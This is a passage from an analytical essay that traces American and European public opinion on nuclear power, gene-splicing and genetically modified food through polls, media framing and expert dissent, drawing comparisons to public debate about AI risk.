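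Critics objected that nobody could list every way a reactor might fail, and that the team had played down cancers that would appear years later. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, but it couldn't say whether the true risk was higher or lower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The dispute was over how much anyone knew about the risk, and it produced no rival estimate for the public to compare with the study's.

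Three General Electric engineers, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, drew more attention when they resigned together in early 1976. They had designed or reviewed control and safety systems for reactors. In his resignation letter, Minor called nuclear reactors and weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". Time's *The San Jose Three* reports that a 1975 fire at a nuclear plant in Alabama had convinced him that some safety systems were inadequate. American plans to sell reactors abroad and India's test of an atomic bomb had also upset him and his colleagues.

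The three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group. Bridenbaugh admitted that its courses might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. They made their decision in December but held back the announcement, which they planned with another member who was running a campaign for Proposition 15, a California ballot measure to restrict nuclear power. General Electric said the three had never told management of any broad concern, and that hundreds of people in the industry thought reactors could be made safe. Time accepted that they were sincere but noted that they had no new arguments.

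That June, after heavy spending by the industry, Californians rejected Proposition 15 by two to one. Voters in six other states turned down similar measures in November. In July 1977, a New York Times–CBS poll found that 69% favoured building more plants and 21% opposed it. The resignations may have won some votes, but they did not turn most Americans against nuclear power.

### A shift before the accident

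By October 1978, supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by about two to one in the Harris poll, down from three to one a few years earlier. Harris also found for the first time that most people would oppose a plant in their own community, by 56% to 35%, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls. In November, 63% of voters in Montana, which had no nuclear plants, approved sharp restrictions on them.

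No American reactor had just had a serious accident, but protest had spread. In May 1977 about 2,000 people demonstrated against two planned reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire, and police arrested more than 1,400 of them. The dispute had also been in the news for years, so it is hard to separate the slow effects of expert dissent, coverage and protest here.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. For several days officials debated whether to evacuate the area, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. Twelve days before the accident, Columbia Pictures had released *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a company that covers it up.

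The plant released little dangerous radiation. Government scientists estimated that it would cause about one extra cancer death among the people living within 50 miles. But about half the core had melted, which nobody knew until years later.

The Harris polls changed as follows:

| Harris poll | Lead of those who wanted more plants |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
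| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Mazur's hypothesis that opposition follows the amount of coverage fits this pattern very well. Support fell when the accident filled the news and recovered as coverage declined. It fell again in the autumn, when a presidential commission's report put the accident back in the news, although no other reactor had failed. But the report severely criticised the industry and its regulator, so people may have been reacting to its findings rather than to the amount of coverage. The recovery was also incomplete, with only 11 of the 25 lost points regained by January.

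Beliefs about safety barely changed. In October 1978, 64% called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, and 67% did the week after the accident. The share who called them "not so safe" rose by only 2 points. This fits poorly with the gateway model, in which people change their policy views because their beliefs about the danger have changed. The accident may instead have led people to give more weight to existing doubts when asked about new plants.

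Some shifts in opinion that appear to be effects of the Three Mile Island accident came before it. The New York Times–CBS poll found that approval of a local nuclear plant dropped from 55% in July 1977 to 38% in April 1979, after the accident, but a Harris poll had already found 35% approval in October 1978.

People also judged the organisations involved. Most Americans thought Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had concealed the danger. In a survey of households that summer, 60% called the company's information "totally useless", while 57% found the governor's information useful and 57% found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's useful. Since all three were describing the same reactor, respondents must have been judging how each had behaved.

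### Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. It released about 7 million curies of radioactive iodine, compared with less than 20 curies at Three Mile Island. The next month, 78% of Americans in an ABC News–Washington Post poll opposed building more nuclear plants, but respondents also opposed closing the existing ones, by 54% to 41%.

Support recovered soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but not after Chernobyl. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa says the public became ambivalent after the first accident and firmly opposed after the second. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. If opposition depended only on how much news coverage there was at the time, it should have dropped long before then. Rosa attributes its persistence to the accidents, the industry's misleading assurances about safety,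 cost and waste, and a growing mistrust of institutions.

### How the media framed nuclear power

In a 1989 article, *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied how the media framed nuclear power. They examined television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 onwards, concentrating on periods when events put it in the news. They sorted the material into "packages", each built around a central idea about what was at stake.

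The "progress" package, which presented nuclear power as a technology that a modern society needed, had hardly any competition until the late 1960s. When part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit in October 1966, journalists paid little attention. They had no established story about dangerous reactors to fit the accident into, and no organised movement was offering one.

By the late 1970s there were several rival "packages", or ways of framing nuclear power. In the "public accountability" package, companies put profit before safety and nobody could hold them responsible. In "soft paths", conservation and solar energy were better than large, centralised technology. In "runaway", people had created something they could no longer control. In "devil's bargain", nuclear power had real benefits but would eventually do terrible harm. Alvin Weinberg, who ran a government nuclear laboratory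 and strongly supported nuclear power, had called it a "Faustian bargain" in 1972, though he thought the bargain worth making.

According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, public accountability and runaway technology became the main frames for interpreting the news after Three Mile Island. Time put an ominous picture of the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for bad construction and management at other plants.

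Gamson and Modigliani think this history helps explain some puzzling poll results, including the fall in support before Three Mile Island, the rebound after the burst of publicity, and the gap between support for nuclear power in general and for a local plant. In their account, the media and the public interpret events in parallel, and people combine the news with their own experience and what their friends say, rather than simply taking their opinions from journalists. That is plausible but difficult to test, because a match between packages and polls does not show which influenced the other. The comparison of Fermi with Three Mile Island is more informative. It suggests that people must already be prepared to see an accident as a warning for it to have much effect, though Fermi was also a smaller emergency in which no governor advised people to leave home.

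### What energy scientists thought

Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter thought the news had misled Americans about what scientists believed. They surveyed energy scientists, and Cohen and Lichter report in *Nuclear Power* that 95% of the 279 who answered wanted to continue developing nuclear power, and 70% wanted to do so rapidly. A separate survey in October 1980 reached 274 people with influence over nuclear policy. Among them, industry executives, financiers, regulators and outside experts mostly agreed with the energy scientists, but the heads of 12 environmental and antinuclear groups all wanted development to stop.

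In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, Rothman and Lichter (1987) compare scientists' views with journalists' attitudes, news coverage and the public's impression of what scientists thought. They conclude that journalists' political beliefs influenced their coverage, and that the coverage was partly responsible for the public's mistaken impression. If they are right, nuclear power is a case of false balance, in which a small minority of scientists got enough attention to make the field look divided.

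One in five of the energy scientists, however, thought the risks of nuclear power were unacceptable. Since 95% wanted to continue developing it, at least 15% must have held both views. A reporter who wrote that experts disagreed about the risks would therefore have been exaggerating less than the 95% figure implies. Many energy scientists had also built their careers on the technology, so they were not fully independent judges of it. As Kahan's work would suggest, people who already disliked nuclear power may have assumed that scientists agreed with them. If so, the mistaken impression was partly a result of opposition rather than its cause.

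Cohen and Lichter go further, saying that the activists had acquired "a kind of veto power" over nuclear development. American utilities did stop ordering reactors, but most of the decline in orders came before the public turned against nuclear power. Utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 and only 11 from 1975 to 1978, because borrowing had become expensive and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

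### The recovery

Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy in March 2025, just below the record of 62% in 2010, and 35% opposed it. Some of the apparent recovery since the 1980s comes from differences between survey questions. Gallup asks about using nuclear energy, not building more plants, and had already found 57% in favour in 1994, when Rosa's figures still show firm opposition to new construction.

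Still, support for nuclear energy has risen from a more recent low in 2016, the only time a majority opposed it in Gallup's series. By March 2026, 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, up from 32% in 2019, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Opposition to a local plant has also fallen, from 63% in 2001 to 53%.

The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 makes it harder to explain this history by accidents or news coverage. It was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl and led the news for weeks, but Gallup's polls found more supporters than opponents of nuclear energy from 2004 through 2015. The majority turned against it in 2016, five years after the disaster.

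Gallup suggests that energy prices affect opinion on nuclear power, noting that petrol was cheap in 2016 and inflation has been high since 2021. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm, finds that people who see energy as a serious problem are more favourable to nuclear power. But Gallup's figures fit this only loosely. Americans were evenly divided on nuclear power in 2022, when 47% of them worried a great deal about the cost and supply of energy. By 2025 that share had fallen to 35%, but support for nuclear power had risen.

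Party leaders may have helped raise support. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up reactor licensing, and Donald Trump has also promoted reactors. When leaders agree, Zaller's model predicts that both parties' voters will become more favourable. On the question about emphasis, support among Democrats rose by 10 points between 2021 and 2026, to 42%. Support among Republicans is 52%, and this party gap is the smallest for any energy source. On the question about use, however, the increase from 2023 to 2025 came from Republicans and independents, and the two parties' voters were still 28 points apart in 2025.

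In 2026, adults under 35 were almost evenly split on having a nuclear plant in their area, while those aged 55 and over opposed one by 59% to 39%. Everyone in the older group was about 15 or older when Chernobyl exploded, and they may have kept a fear that younger people never acquired. Older people could also be warier of new construction for other reasons.

### Which view explains the most?

Dissenting experts came first, raising questions about radiation and cooling before most people had heard of either issue, and they gave Nader and the protesters much of their case. But after six years of this dissent, nearly two-thirds of the public still wanted more nuclear power, so dissent alone was not enough to turn opinion. Coverage best explains the swings of 1979, but it can't explain why opposition lasted after Chernobyl or why Fukushima didn't produce an American majority against nuclear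 energy.

This case offers little evidence that party leaders first turned the public against nuclear power. Presidents Nixon and Ford both wanted a large expansion, and opposition grew anyway. Trust and experience better explain the attitudes that lasted, such as the reluctance to live near a plant and the anger at Metropolitan Edison. Even *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review written to help people promote nuclear energy, says that better messages will not be enough and that the industry needs to be more open, consult its neighbours and finish projects on time. But this explanation did not predict when opinion would change, which depended more on an accident and the coverage of it.

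### How similar is AI?

The General Electric engineers resemble Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a warning about human extinction. All of them knew the technology and gave up good jobs, which is some evidence that they were sincere, but many colleagues with similar knowledge stayed. The nuclear case suggests that such resignations can attract great attention without deciding a vote a few months later.

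The nuclear and AI disputes also both involve a small chance of an enormous disaster, which is frightening and hard to estimate. Rasmussen's team at least had records of how often pumps and valves failed. AI researchers who estimate the chance of extinction have no comparable records for a system that doesn't exist yet, so a public dispute over their numbers could last longer. AI researchers are also much more divided than energy scientists were in 1980.

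Nuclear power stations had fixed sites, so opponents could organise the neighbours, attend licensing hearings and occupy the site. Most AI reaches people through a phone or computer, with no obvious place to protest. Data centres are an exception. Gallup finds that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly oppose it. Fewer oppose a local nuclear plant. But people can object to a data centre's noise or its use of water and power without having a view on whether people could control advanced AI.

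Most Americans never used a reactor, and electricity from uranium runs a refrigerator just as electricity from coal does, so they had to judge nuclear power by what others told them and by the occasional accident. Hundreds of millions of people use AI directly. A user who finds a chatbot helpful, or catches it inventing a fact, has firsthand evidence of a kind that most Americans lacked about nuclear power in 1979, although experience with today's systems may be a poor guide to more powerful ones.

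## Gene-splicing and genetically modified food: why similar disputes ended differently

Nuclear power had accidents, so it is hard to tell whether Americans turned against it because of the accidents or because of what people said about it. Genetic engineering has had no comparable disaster. In the 1970s biologists warned that joining genes from different organisms might start an epidemic, but the alarm faded within about five years. In the 1990s companies used much the same technique to alter crops. Most scientists considered the food safe, but Europeans largely refused it, and many Americans ate it regularly but told pollsters they disapproved of it.

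### The biologists' own warning

*Recombinant DNA* is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. For example, a biologist can put the human gene for insulin into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, its descendants all carry the gene, so a vat of them can produce insulin cheaply. Biologists worried about what might happen if altered bacteria escaped. *Science as Ideology* (Dornan, 1987) describes two of the worst scenarios that the press discussed. In one, a virus made for cancer research spread incurable disease. In the other, a microbe made to clean up oil spills ate the world's oil supplies.

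Two scientists raised the possible dangers of gene-splicing in the journal *Science* in September 1973, but the public took little notice. The following July, Baltimore, Zinder and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could assess them. Paul Berg of Stanford, who led the group, had planned such an experiment himself. The signatories reasoned that the work might be dangerous but had no evidence that it was. Peterson (1996), in *Biotechnology in the Public Eye, 1973-1994*, writes that by all reports laboratories around the world complied.

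The group announced its request at a press conference on 18 July 1974. The *Philadelphia Bulletin* ran the headline "Genetic scientists seek ban — world health peril feared." The scientists disliked this sort of coverage and decided to keep more control over reporters at the meeting.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 140 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now thought there was no danger. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, by the historian of science Cobb (2025), recounts him heckling that nobody could even measure the risks. Most participants still accepted rules, partly because they expected the government to impose stricter ones otherwise. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk, from minimal to high, with stronger containment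 at each higher level. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on a similar scheme.

The organisers at first wanted no journalists, then considered inviting two, and finally admitted 16. Reporters had to stay for the whole meeting and could not publish until it ended. They could bring only small cameras, which kept television out. The science writer June Goodfield thought these arrangements had worked very well, and noted that three prize-winning articles came out of the meeting.

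Dornan names two works that dispute this favourable view: Michael Altimore's 1982 study of press coverage, *The Social Construction of a Scientific Controversy*, and a more detailed 1986 work by Rae Goodell. Goodell argued that reporters who spent days among molecular biologists came to see the problem as the biologists did, as a narrow question of health risks that researchers could manage themselves. Few reporters asked why the organisers had not invited more specialists in epidemics or workplace safety. The organisers later cited the reporters' presence as evidence of "public participation".

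### Cambridge takes a vote

The dispute became local in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings that June and July, where residents watched George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, oppose the laboratory and several of his colleagues defend it. The city council asked for a pause in the riskier work and appointed a review board of eight residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, among them a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer.

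The board spent more than a hundred hours on the question. It questioned scientists from both sides and held a mock trial in which the two sides cross-examined each other. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research, with more safeguards than the NIH required and a city committee to oversee it. The council enacted the recommendations the next month. The board added that a group of mostly lay people could educate itself about a technical matter and reach a fair decision.

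Open disagreement between experts does not always turn people against a technology. These eight had heard more of it than almost any other lay people in the country, and they did not vote no. The result does not refute Mazur's hypothesis, which is about casual readers who remember only that there was a quarrel. But it suggests that the effect he describes depends on people having neither the time to examine a dispute nor the power to set conditions.

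Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* reports that many other towns took up the issue and that molecular biology reached local front pages for the first time. Scientists disagreed about more than safety. In Time's *Doomsday*, Robert Sinsheimer of Caltech worried about crossing a natural barrier between species, and the biochemist Erwin Chargaff asked whether scientists had the right to counteract millions of years of evolution to satisfy their curiosity. Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School offered to drink some of the material to prove that the technique was safe.

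### How the alarm faded

At the start of 1977, federal legislation on gene-splicing seemed inevitable. Some of the bills would have set up panels made up mainly of non-scientists and let towns adopt stricter rules than the national ones. By late 1978 the bills had stalled, and it was clear that only a serious accident would revive them.

Goodell credits a lobbying campaign by scientists, who told Congress that new data showed the risks were much smaller than people had thought. They also said that most biologists were now satisfied, including many who had raised the alarm.

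Evidence supported the first argument. Infectious disease specialists agreed almost unanimously that K12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, could not live in a normal human gut. They also thought a bit of foreign DNA was very unlikely to make it dangerous. But Barbara Culliton suggested in *Science* that lobbyists stressed the new data partly to give legislators a respectable reason to change their minds.

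The second argument is harder to assess, because dissent had become risky. Goodell reports that some scientists heard that criticism might endanger their grants or promotions, and that leading researchers refused interviews to journalists who also planned to talk to opponents. In January 1978 an editorial in *Science* warned that a scientist who "furnished the pretext for restrictive legislation" could expect ill will from the people he or she most wanted to impress. Congressman Richard Ottinger, who wanted regulation, publicly objected to the warning. Opinions formed under such pressure are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Later experience has supported the consensus, however, since biologists came to do such experiments routinely and the epidemics they had imagined did not follow.

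Newspapers followed the scientists' lead. Nancy Pfund and Laura Hofstadter examined newspapers, magazines and journals from 1976 to early 1980. According to Peterson, they found that critics appeared regularly until mid-1977 but rarely by the end of that year, after mainstream scientists had suggested there was nothing left to debate. From about 1979, coverage was mainly about business. *Newsweek* hailed "the miracle of spliced genes", and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria.

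Polling from the 1970s is too sparse to show how closely the public followed this change. A 1986 Harris survey for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that 66% of Americans thought genetic engineering would make life better, while 52% thought its products were at least somewhat likely to endanger people or the environment. Many people evidently held both opinions. They were still worried, but newspapers no longer reported an active dispute.

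### Was Asilomar a model or an evasion?

Many scientists remember Asilomar as proof that researchers can govern themselves. Gene-splicing researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, voluntarily paused their work, and resumed it under rules that became government policy.

Critics think the meeting mainly protected scientists from outside control. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) reports that the scientists asked the NIH for oversight because they feared Congress might pass a law, and that they proposed having other scientists review the experiments. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that historians and social scientists accused the scientists at the meeting of endangering trust in science by leaving the public out of the central discussions.

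A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick. The participants did not discuss biological weapons either, apparently because a recent treaty had banned them. But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved.

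The fiftieth anniversary revived the argument. Hurlbut (2025) wrote in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

Hurlbut's claim is plausible but hard to test. People accepted engineered insulin, which would be surprising if Asilomar had made them distrust genetic engineering in general. The strongest resistance to engineered food came from Europe, where fewer people would have heard of Asilomar.

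The historian Luis Campos and the other organisers of an anniversary meeting tried to correct the earlier exclusions. In February 2025 they brought about 300 people to the same place, including social scientists, campaigners, artists and members of indigenous groups. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, 60 were younger participants called "next-generation leaders". The group was too varied to agree on one set of rules, so it published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Two of them, on using genetic engineering in conservation, only set out the arguments on either side.

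Cobb notes that despite the wider attendance, participants hardly discussed altering human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The organisers had wanted to cover the virus experiments. In *On Trust*, Kong (2025), who took part, called the gathering "our own collective bubble". The campaign site GMWatch complained that journalists had to register and identify themselves. Cobb concludes that people need to debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality, and he thinks this moment has already passed for AI.

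### Rats, potatoes and butterflies

Farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops either survived a weedkiller or made a protein that killed insects. American soya reached Europe that autumn with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which they were eating.

On 10 August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. He thought it unfair to use the public as guinea pigs. He had not yet published his data. The institute suspended him within days, and he never worked there again.

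The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects. Pusztai's team compared rats that ate these potatoes with rats that ate ordinary potatoes and rats that ate ordinary potatoes plus the lectin. If only the first group suffered, something about the genetic modification itself must have been responsible, which would cast doubt on other GM foods. But the differences between the groups could easily have come from chance or malnutrition. Each group contained only a few rats, potatoes are a poor diet for a rat, and the GM potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in starch and protein.

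In February 1999 about twenty scientists from several countries publicly supported Pusztai. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the work flawed in design, execution and analysis. *The Lancet* published part of it that October, with a critical commentary, and critics accused the journal of making bad research respectable. Many people took the suspension as a sign that a scientist had been silenced for finding the wrong answer. The Royal Society's verdict addressed the quality of his experiment but could do little to dispel that suspicion.

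The American dispute that year was about whether insect-resistant maize harmed monarch butterflies. In May 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that they had fed monarch caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with the maize's pollen. After four days 56% were alive, compared with all of those fed leaves with ordinary pollen or none. The experiment showed that the pollen could kill monarchs, but it didn't measure how much of it they would encounter outdoors. Field studies published by several teams in 2001 found that monarchs rarely ate enough to be harmed and that the risk from the main commercial varieties was negligible. One variety was much more toxic, but farmers grew little of it and its makers were already withdrawing it.

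Nisbet and Huge write that the butterfly study prompted journalists to question the safety of GM farming more actively and helped bring large American environmental groups into the dispute. Researchers answered the question the study raised within about two years, much faster than they could settle a dispute about small doses of radiation. But their field measurements made a less compelling news story than the study's dead caterpillars.

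### Britain asks its public

The scientists' support for Pusztai set off a press campaign in February 1999. The *Daily Mail* attacked "Frankenstein foods", the *Independent on Sunday* campaigned for a halt, and the *Daily Mirror* showed the prime minister, Tony Blair, as Frankenstein's monster for saying he was happy to eat GM food. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

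Opinion had started to turn before these headlines. In the autumn of 1998, Stan Greenberg, a pollster working for the American seed company Monsanto, described an "ongoing collapse" in British support for GM food in a memo that Greenpeace later published. Monsanto had just spent about £1 million on advertisements to reassure the British. Mazur would expect such reassurance to backfire, but the advertisements ran in the same summer as Pusztai's broadcast, so it is impossible to say which did more damage.

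In the summer of 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?". Organisers and volunteers held more than 600 local meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half of them said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food.

Anyone could take part, so the debate attracted people who already cared. A survey of a representative sample at about the same time found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% took neither side. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the issue to discuss it in small groups. After two weeks of reading and talking, they were more willing to accept that GM crops might help medicine or poor countries, but also more worried about the risks. The official report concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they learned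 more, and that many distrusted both the government and the companies.

The opposite happened in Cambridge. The Cambridge board had months, could summon experts, and knew the council would probably act on its advice, whereas people at "GM Nation?" had a few weeks and good reason to suspect that ministers had already decided. The questions also differed, since the board was judging whether one kind of laboratory was safe, while the British were asked whether they wanted GM crops at all. In 2004 the government approved one variety of maize with conditions, but the manufacturer withdrew it.

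In late 1998 the European Union also stopped approving new GM crops. Nisbet and Huge write that American regulators judged the finished product, so they required no special label if it was substantially the same as ordinary food, while European governments treated genetic modification as a distinct process with social as well as health consequences, and consulted consumer groups, unions and environmentalists. The United States challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization in 2003, and Europe began approving a few products again in 2004. In 2006 the organisation ruled that the delays had broken trade rules, without deciding whether GM food was safe.

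### How different were Europeans and Americans?

In 2002 the Pew Research Center asked people in many countries whether "scientifically altered" fruit and vegetables were good because they increased yields, or bad because they might harm health and the environment. The shares who called them bad were:

| Country | Bad |
|---|---|
| France | 89% |
| Germany | 81% |
| Italy | 74% |
| Britain | 65% |
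| Canada | 63% |
| United States | 55% |

Americans were less hostile, but most still chose "bad". They were already divided in 1994, when the first genetically engineered vegetable, the slow-ripening Flavr Savr tomato, reached American shops. In a survey from that year that Peterson cites, 44% favoured genetically engineered food and 47% opposed it. When Gallup asked in 2001 about biotechnology in farming and food production, 52% supported it and 38% opposed it, probably because "biotechnology" sounds better than "scientifically altered".

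The larger difference was in how much people thought about the issue. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled millions of boxes, and StarLink's maker dismissed executives and expected to lose about $100 million. Yet American concern stayed low, and regulation barely changed. A European government could hardly have ignored such an event, but most Americans who disliked GM food did not think about it often enough to demand action.

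Scientists and the American public also disagreed about GM food. In surveys that Pew published in 2015, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought it was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of adults. That 51-point gap was the widest on any of the 13 scientific issues Pew compared. The association's members come from every field, and many of them know little about crops. But in 2016 a National Academies committee reviewed the research and found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to health than ordinary ones.

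Later surveys show no sign of the public moving closer to scientists' view. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who said GM food was worse for health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. In a Pew survey published in 2020, 27% of Americans called GM food safe and 38% called it unsafe. The fall from 37% to 27% in the share calling it safe does not prove that people had become more worried, because the later question let them say they did not know enough, and about a third did. Across the 20 countries in that survey, a median of 13% called GM food safe and 48% called it unsafe.

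GM food has become a somewhat less urgent issue in Europe. When the European Food Safety Authority asked people in 2019 to choose their main concerns from a list of food risks, 27% included GM ingredients, fewer than chose pesticides or antibiotic residues in meat.

### Why the same science met different publics

The National Academies use GM food as an example of an issue that is controversial in Europe but not in the United States, and point to differences in history, culture and politics. Four more specific explanations are common.

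British ministers spent years telling people that beef was safe despite mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably killed people, and the first shipments of GM soya arrived a few months later. Like Wynne's sheep farmers, people had reason to doubt the next official reassurance about food. American regulators had not been publicly embarrassed in this way. *Worlds Apart?*, a 1999 comparison by George Gaskell and colleagues, found that Americans had much more confidence in their regulators.

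But mad cow disease can't explain the whole difference. Britain had by far the most cases, yet the British were less hostile to GM food than the French, Germans or Italians. In April 1997 more than a fifth of Austrian voters signed a petition against genetic engineering, more than four years before Austria found its first infected cow. The scandal probably strengthened existing doubts and made official denials useless.

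*News coverage.* American newspapers published little about GM crops. Nisbet and Huge found 767 articles in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004, with fewer than 20 a year for most of the 1990s. Coverage peaked at 155 articles in 2000, eight of them on a front page. By comparison, the two papers published nearly 500 articles on stem cells in the first eight months of 2001. Most of the GM articles were about regulations and markets, and business or science reporters wrote many of them. American opinion pages leaned in favor of GM food, unlike Britain's. PANNA, a campaign group, describes a count of 40 opinion articles in American newspapers and magazines between 1999 and 2001, of which 31 supported GM food and seven were critical.

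Mazur would expect little coverage to produce little opposition, which fits the contrast between the United States and Britain. His hypothesis fits less well within the United States, where coverage rose several-fold in 2000 without a matching rise in concern, though 155 articles may still have been too few for most people to notice. Coverage was low partly because of how officials made decisions. Nisbet and Huge argue that specialised agencies settled the main questions in the 1980s with little involvement from Congress, so political reporters had no conflict to cover.

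Greenpeace and similar groups campaigned in both Europe and America but had better targets in Europe. A few supermarket chains sold much of Britain's food under their own names, and none wanted to be the last to sell GM products. European rules also required labels, so shoppers could refuse GM products and campaigns could easily show results. In America, GM maize and soya were already nearly everywhere in the food supply, and nobody had to label them.

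Campaigners did not necessarily create the opposition. Bauer and Gaskell argue in *Biotechnology* that public resistance often signals a problem with the technology rather than a fault in the public. Vermont provides some evidence that people object partly to having no choice. In July 2016 it briefly became the only American state to require labels on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition there fell by 19% compared with the rest of the country. Vermont is small and unusual, but opposition should have risen if labels mainly frightened people.

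People with diabetes can see what they gain from engineered insulin, which keeps them alive. An insect-resistant tomato helps the farmer and the seed company, but shoppers get the same tomato with a possible risk. This difference would explain why Europeans who rejected GM food still accepted medical biotechnology. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée that was cheaper than ordinary purée. It sold well until the dispute grew, and they withdrew it in 1999. A visible benefit can win customers, but it did not protect this product once people had begun to distrust GM food. Benefit also does little to explain why Europeans and Americans reacted differently, because American shoppers gained no more from herbicide-resistant soya than Europeans did.

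Of these explanations, differences in how decisions were made seem to matter most for how loud the dispute became. They affected how much coverage it got, who could take part and whether shoppers had a product to refuse. Trust better explains why reassurance failed in Europe.

### Which views fit which dispute

The dispute over recombinant DNA is the best evidence so far that people follow the experts. Researchers raised the alarm, and it subsided after most of them publicly agreed that they had been too worried. But coverage of the danger rose and fell at the same time, and Pfund and Hofstadter's findings suggest that journalists stopped quoting critics because mainstream scientists had moved on. Without regular polls, nobody can separate the effect of the scientists' agreement from that of the drop in coverage.

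GM food is much harder to explain on that view. Scientific bodies rejected Pusztai's conclusions and field studies answered the monarch question, yet opposition lasted for decades. A supporter of the gateway model could reply that most people never heard that scientists agreed. In 2015, 67% of Americans told Pew that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops, and a year later only 14% thought almost all scientists agreed that GM food was safe. The reply may be right, but people who dislike GM food also have a motive to think the experts are unsure.

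Values partly explain why opposition to GM food persisted despite scientific consensus. In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed GM food. Of those opponents, 71% said they would want it banned however small the risks and great the benefits. A safety study cannot persuade someone who holds that position. But people presumably held similar values when GM food was a minor issue, so values do not explain why controversy broke out in Britain in 1999.

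Party leaders had little influence on either dispute. American presidents rarely mentioned GM crops, and Congress let early bills to require labels fail, so voters had few cues to follow. When Congress passed a national disclosure law in July 2016, overriding Vermont's, members of both parties voted for it. In Britain, Blair defended GM food while the Conservative leader, William Hague, called for a moratorium. Blair's enthusiasm did little to stop the general decline in support, though Labour supporters should have become more favourable if voters had been following their leaders. People who already distrusted the government about food had no reason to trust it on GM food just because they had voted for it.

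## How the press has carried disputes over human-level AI, 1973 to 2025

AI researchers argued in public for half a century before most people took much notice, whereas experts' warnings about nuclear power and gene-splicing grew into national arguments within a few years. Until about 2014, newspapers and broadcasters usually covered each dispute as a story about one critic, and the next critic had to win the public's attention again.

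### Lone critics, 1973 to 2005

The Science Research Council, which funded British AI research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill studied fluid flow and had never worked on AI. He saw some value in automating particular tasks and in computer models of the brain, but thought attempts to build general-purpose robots had largely failed. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among ten moves at each step has 10 billion sequences to consider after ten steps, so methods that work on a toy problem can be hopeless on a realistic one.

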